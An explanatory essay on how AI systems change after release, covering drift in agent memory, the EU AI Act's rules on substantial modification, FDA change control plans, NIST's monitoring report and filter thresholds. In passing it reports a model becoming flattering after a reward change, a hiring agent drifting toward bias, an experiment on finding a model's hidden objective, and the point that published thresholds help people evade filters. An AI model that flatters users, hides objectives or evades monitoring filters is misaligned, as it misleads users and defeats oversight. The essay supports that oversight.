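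In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. That is likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying language model. Lowering the score changes who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

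CERRE suggests that the European Commission's guidelines should list changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among those that can alter a system's risks. The Commission was still preparing the guidelines in June 2026. If it adopted this suggestion, a provider that adjusted a threshold to reduce false alarms might have to show that the system still met the requirements.

When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to product law, allows the company to skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This is harder to apply to language models, because a change aimed at one behaviour can alter others. For instance, OpenAI's reward for one playful personality also changed how the model wrote when that personality was not in use.

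### Why gradual drift fits badly

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can change while in use. The first is variation by design, as when an agent chooses among documented tools or retrieves different documents. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and covered it in the assessment. The second is an agent updating its own weights after release, which may well be a substantial modification unless the assessment covered that learning. The third and hardest case is gradual, unplanned drift, for example when an agent's stored memory slowly changes how the agent works.

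The difficulty comes from the product law the Act builds on. The Blue Guide treats updated software as a new product if three conditions are all met: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the risk has increased or changed in nature, and the company supplies the modified product. That test suits a firmware update, which has a date, a version number and someone who issued it.

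Suppose a hiring agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and after a year it favours applicants from one part of town. The vendor issued no update and supplied nothing new, and no single note caused this, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did when the vendor assessed it. Article 3(23) helps a little, because its definition requires only a change and does not mention a new supply of the product, but someone still has to decide when hundreds of small changes amount to a substantial one.

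To make that decision possible, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at fixed intervals. The provider would compare the agent's behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment, set how much drift triggers a review, and record how it decides whether a change is substantial. Without such records, the provider could not tell drift from random variation.

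They conclude that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace the agent's drift. This is a plausible reading of the Act's requirements, since a provider that cannot detect drift can hardly show that the agent has remained accurate. But they present it as current law, and the Omnibus has since postponed the requirements. They also cite Rath's simulation as an empirical study of drift. Their legal argument holds without it, because the duty to monitor applies however common drift is.

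Drift can also come from outside a system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different from those the alarm system was tested on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Taken separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because the alarm system is unchanged and the update to the scoring system was part of an approved plan. A filter tuned to one language model is in the same position as the alarm system when that model changes.

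### Approving changes in advance

The hospital's plan shows one way to avoid the problem of distinct changes. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, changes in a system that keeps learning are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment. This gives the provider a reason to make its first assessment broad, which takes more work but makes later changes more likely to fall within it.

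The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the FDA's review.

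A retailer could write a similar plan for its refund filter, though no law requires one. For each new model version, it would run its stored examples through the filter and reset the threshold to keep false positives at 0.1 per cent. It would switch to the new version only if the filter still caught 95 per cent of the stored violations. The plan has to measure every version against the original baseline, because if each update could lose one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95 to 85 per cent and triple the leaks.

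Much less of this carries over to a general-purpose model. A device that looks for one disease on scans has a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate, so its manufacturer can say in advance which changes would be acceptable. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to define their purpose, so there is no assessed baseline for judging changes. An AI company also cannot list the effects of its next round of training. For example, OpenAI did not plan the flattery that followed when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward signals.

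An AI company could still commit to a procedure, such as running the same published tests before every release, giving customers two months with the old and new versions side by side, and restoring the old version if certain results got worse. Approval of such a plan would cover how the company makes changes, without requiring it to predict their effects. The plan would not cover drift that builds up in a customer's own memory store, which the company may never see.

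### Duties for general-purpose models

Separate rules in the AI Act have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. They require providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

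Up-to-date documentation is a form of disclosure, but a much weaker one than advance notice of every change. A company could replace the serving software or adjust a misuse classifier without altering anything its documentation has to describe. It is also unclear when a trial becomes a release. Companies often test a new version by routing some live users to it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

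A company that turns a general chat system into a hiring tool takes on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even though it cannot inspect the underlying model. To address this, the Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to provide the information, technical access and other help that the tool's provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. For a retailer, such an agreement could be more useful than general documentation because it could require notice before changes to the model, the serving software or the built-in filters.

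The Act gives access mainly to authorities, not to the public or independent researchers. National authorities can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code of high-risk systems. The AI Office can investigate general-purpose models. The Omnibus gives it sole supervision of most AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. If the retailer builds its hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority generally supervises the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. Investigating a change in the tool's behaviour might therefore require both authorities.

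### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST's report on monitoring, known as AI 800-4, imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories:

| Category | What an organisation would ask about the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still apply the refund policy correctly? |
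| Operational | Does it answer reliably and quickly enough? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies and know that it is an AI? |
| Security | Can someone misuse it or break into it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and standards? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people and society more widely? |

Participants repeatedly asked for trusted guidelines. Many did not know what to measure, how to set a baseline or what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists drift detection among the main barriers. Drift is harder to detect because there are no correct answers to compare with live outputs, a problem the retailer would face when it tried to label rare violations.

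Another gap was the lack of visibility into models and the data behind them. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Developers may also not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them.

Information about failures is also poorly shared. Participants were unsure where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. News outlets would be unlikely to report a slow rise in wrongful refunds.

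The findings reflect what practitioners talked about, which may differ from what causes the most harm. The organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops, and the literature review stopped at June 2025. Rao and colleagues present their work as a record of problems and prescribe no method for solving them. They don't say how often to monitor, when to retest a system or who should repair a fault. A retailer could use the six categories as a checklist but would have to set its own sample sizes and alarm levels.

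The table compares what each of these instruments requires.

| Instrument | Check before release | Monitoring afterwards | Disclosure of changes | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, often by the provider itself | Yes, under the provider's own plan | New assessment after a substantial modification | Authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, plus evaluation if there is systemic risk | Mainly for models with systemic risk | Up-to-date documentation | The AI Office |
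| FDA change control plans | Yes, by the FDA | Tests of each planned change | Records of changes made under the plan | The FDA |
| NIST AI 800-4 | None | None | None | None |

### Making changes easier to see

Change notices would address the most basic problem, which is that a deployer may not know when to retest its filter. If the AI company emailed the retailer about every new backend label of the kind Ristea and Mavroudis recorded, an email would arrive every day or two, and the retailer might soon stop reading them. If the company reported only the changes it considered important, it could leave out ones that matter, as OpenAI did when it expected GPT-4o's update to be subtle. A sensible compromise would be a complete machine-readable log, with a direct warning when weights, hidden instructions or filters change.

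Version pinning, in which a customer stays on a specific dated version of a model, gives the retailer time to test its filter before moving to a new version. Pinning usually keeps the weights the same, but the serving software and the provider's filters may still change. A pinned model also misses later repairs, and the provider will eventually withdraw it.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a filter begins to miss more violations, the provider does not have to report this under the rule until a missed violation leads to a serious incident. Reports of near misses would give earlier warning, but companies have little reason to volunteer them if they attract lawsuits or bad publicity.

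An independent audit can check a company's claims, but it describes the system only at the time of the audit. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events. Evaluators who worked inside an AI company for months could follow changes as engineers made them and compare internal results with public statements. But they would depend on the company for access and might grow reluctant to criticise it. Their contract would need to protect their right to publish and specify what the company may redact.

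A safety case could help evaluators decide what to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. In its own safety case, the retailer might claim that no more than ten wrongful refund promises reach customers each month. It would have to show that the assistant breaks the policy at most 200 times a month and that the filter catches at least 95 per cent of those replies, leaving at most ten. It would also list events that would undermine each claim, such as a new model or a change of policy.

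In the bad month, the filter caught only 47.5 per cent of 200 violations. The claim about the number of violations would still hold, but the claim about the filter would be false, and the retailer would discover this only if it measured the detection rate again. A safety case for a changing system therefore needs a date for rechecking each claim, and preferably a reviewer who did not write it.

### Objections to disclosure and access

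Cost was one of the most concrete obstacles that workshop participants described. They cited computing power, human reviewers and the difficulty of hiring people who understand AI. Some checks, such as the hourly test with borderline prompts, cost very little, but human labels are still expensive, so it makes sense to require more monitoring of a hiring tool or a medical system than of an assistant that handles refunds. The Omnibus partly does this by letting all small and medium-sized providers set up simpler quality management systems.

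Privacy is a harder objection, because the logs that reveal drift contain customers' conversations. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user. A company can publish totals instead, but these may hide a fault that affects one small group. It can also keep the logs on its own computers and let an auditor run approved searches there.

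The EU's Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also may not pass it to anyone else, so an outside auditor could not simply take a copy.

Companies also object that their models and training are trade secrets. This is a good reason to keep weights and training data from competitors, but a weak reason to hide that something has changed. A customer can use a content hash to detect a new file without learning anything about its contents, and a company can publish a dated notice that a filter has changed without describing how. Regulators and auditors sometimes need more detail, which they can receive under a duty of confidentiality. The public then has to trust their judgement,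 so it helps if they can at least publish their conclusions.

Security gives companies a stronger reason to withhold some details. A published threshold or list of blocked phrases could help people write requests that get past a filter, and every extra person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Publishing detection rates for each kind of violation would show attackers where the filter is weakest. A company could instead publish the overall rate and the date of the last test, and give the breakdown only to vetted evaluators. A deployer that relies on the filter may also need the breakdown, at least for the violations that matter to its business.
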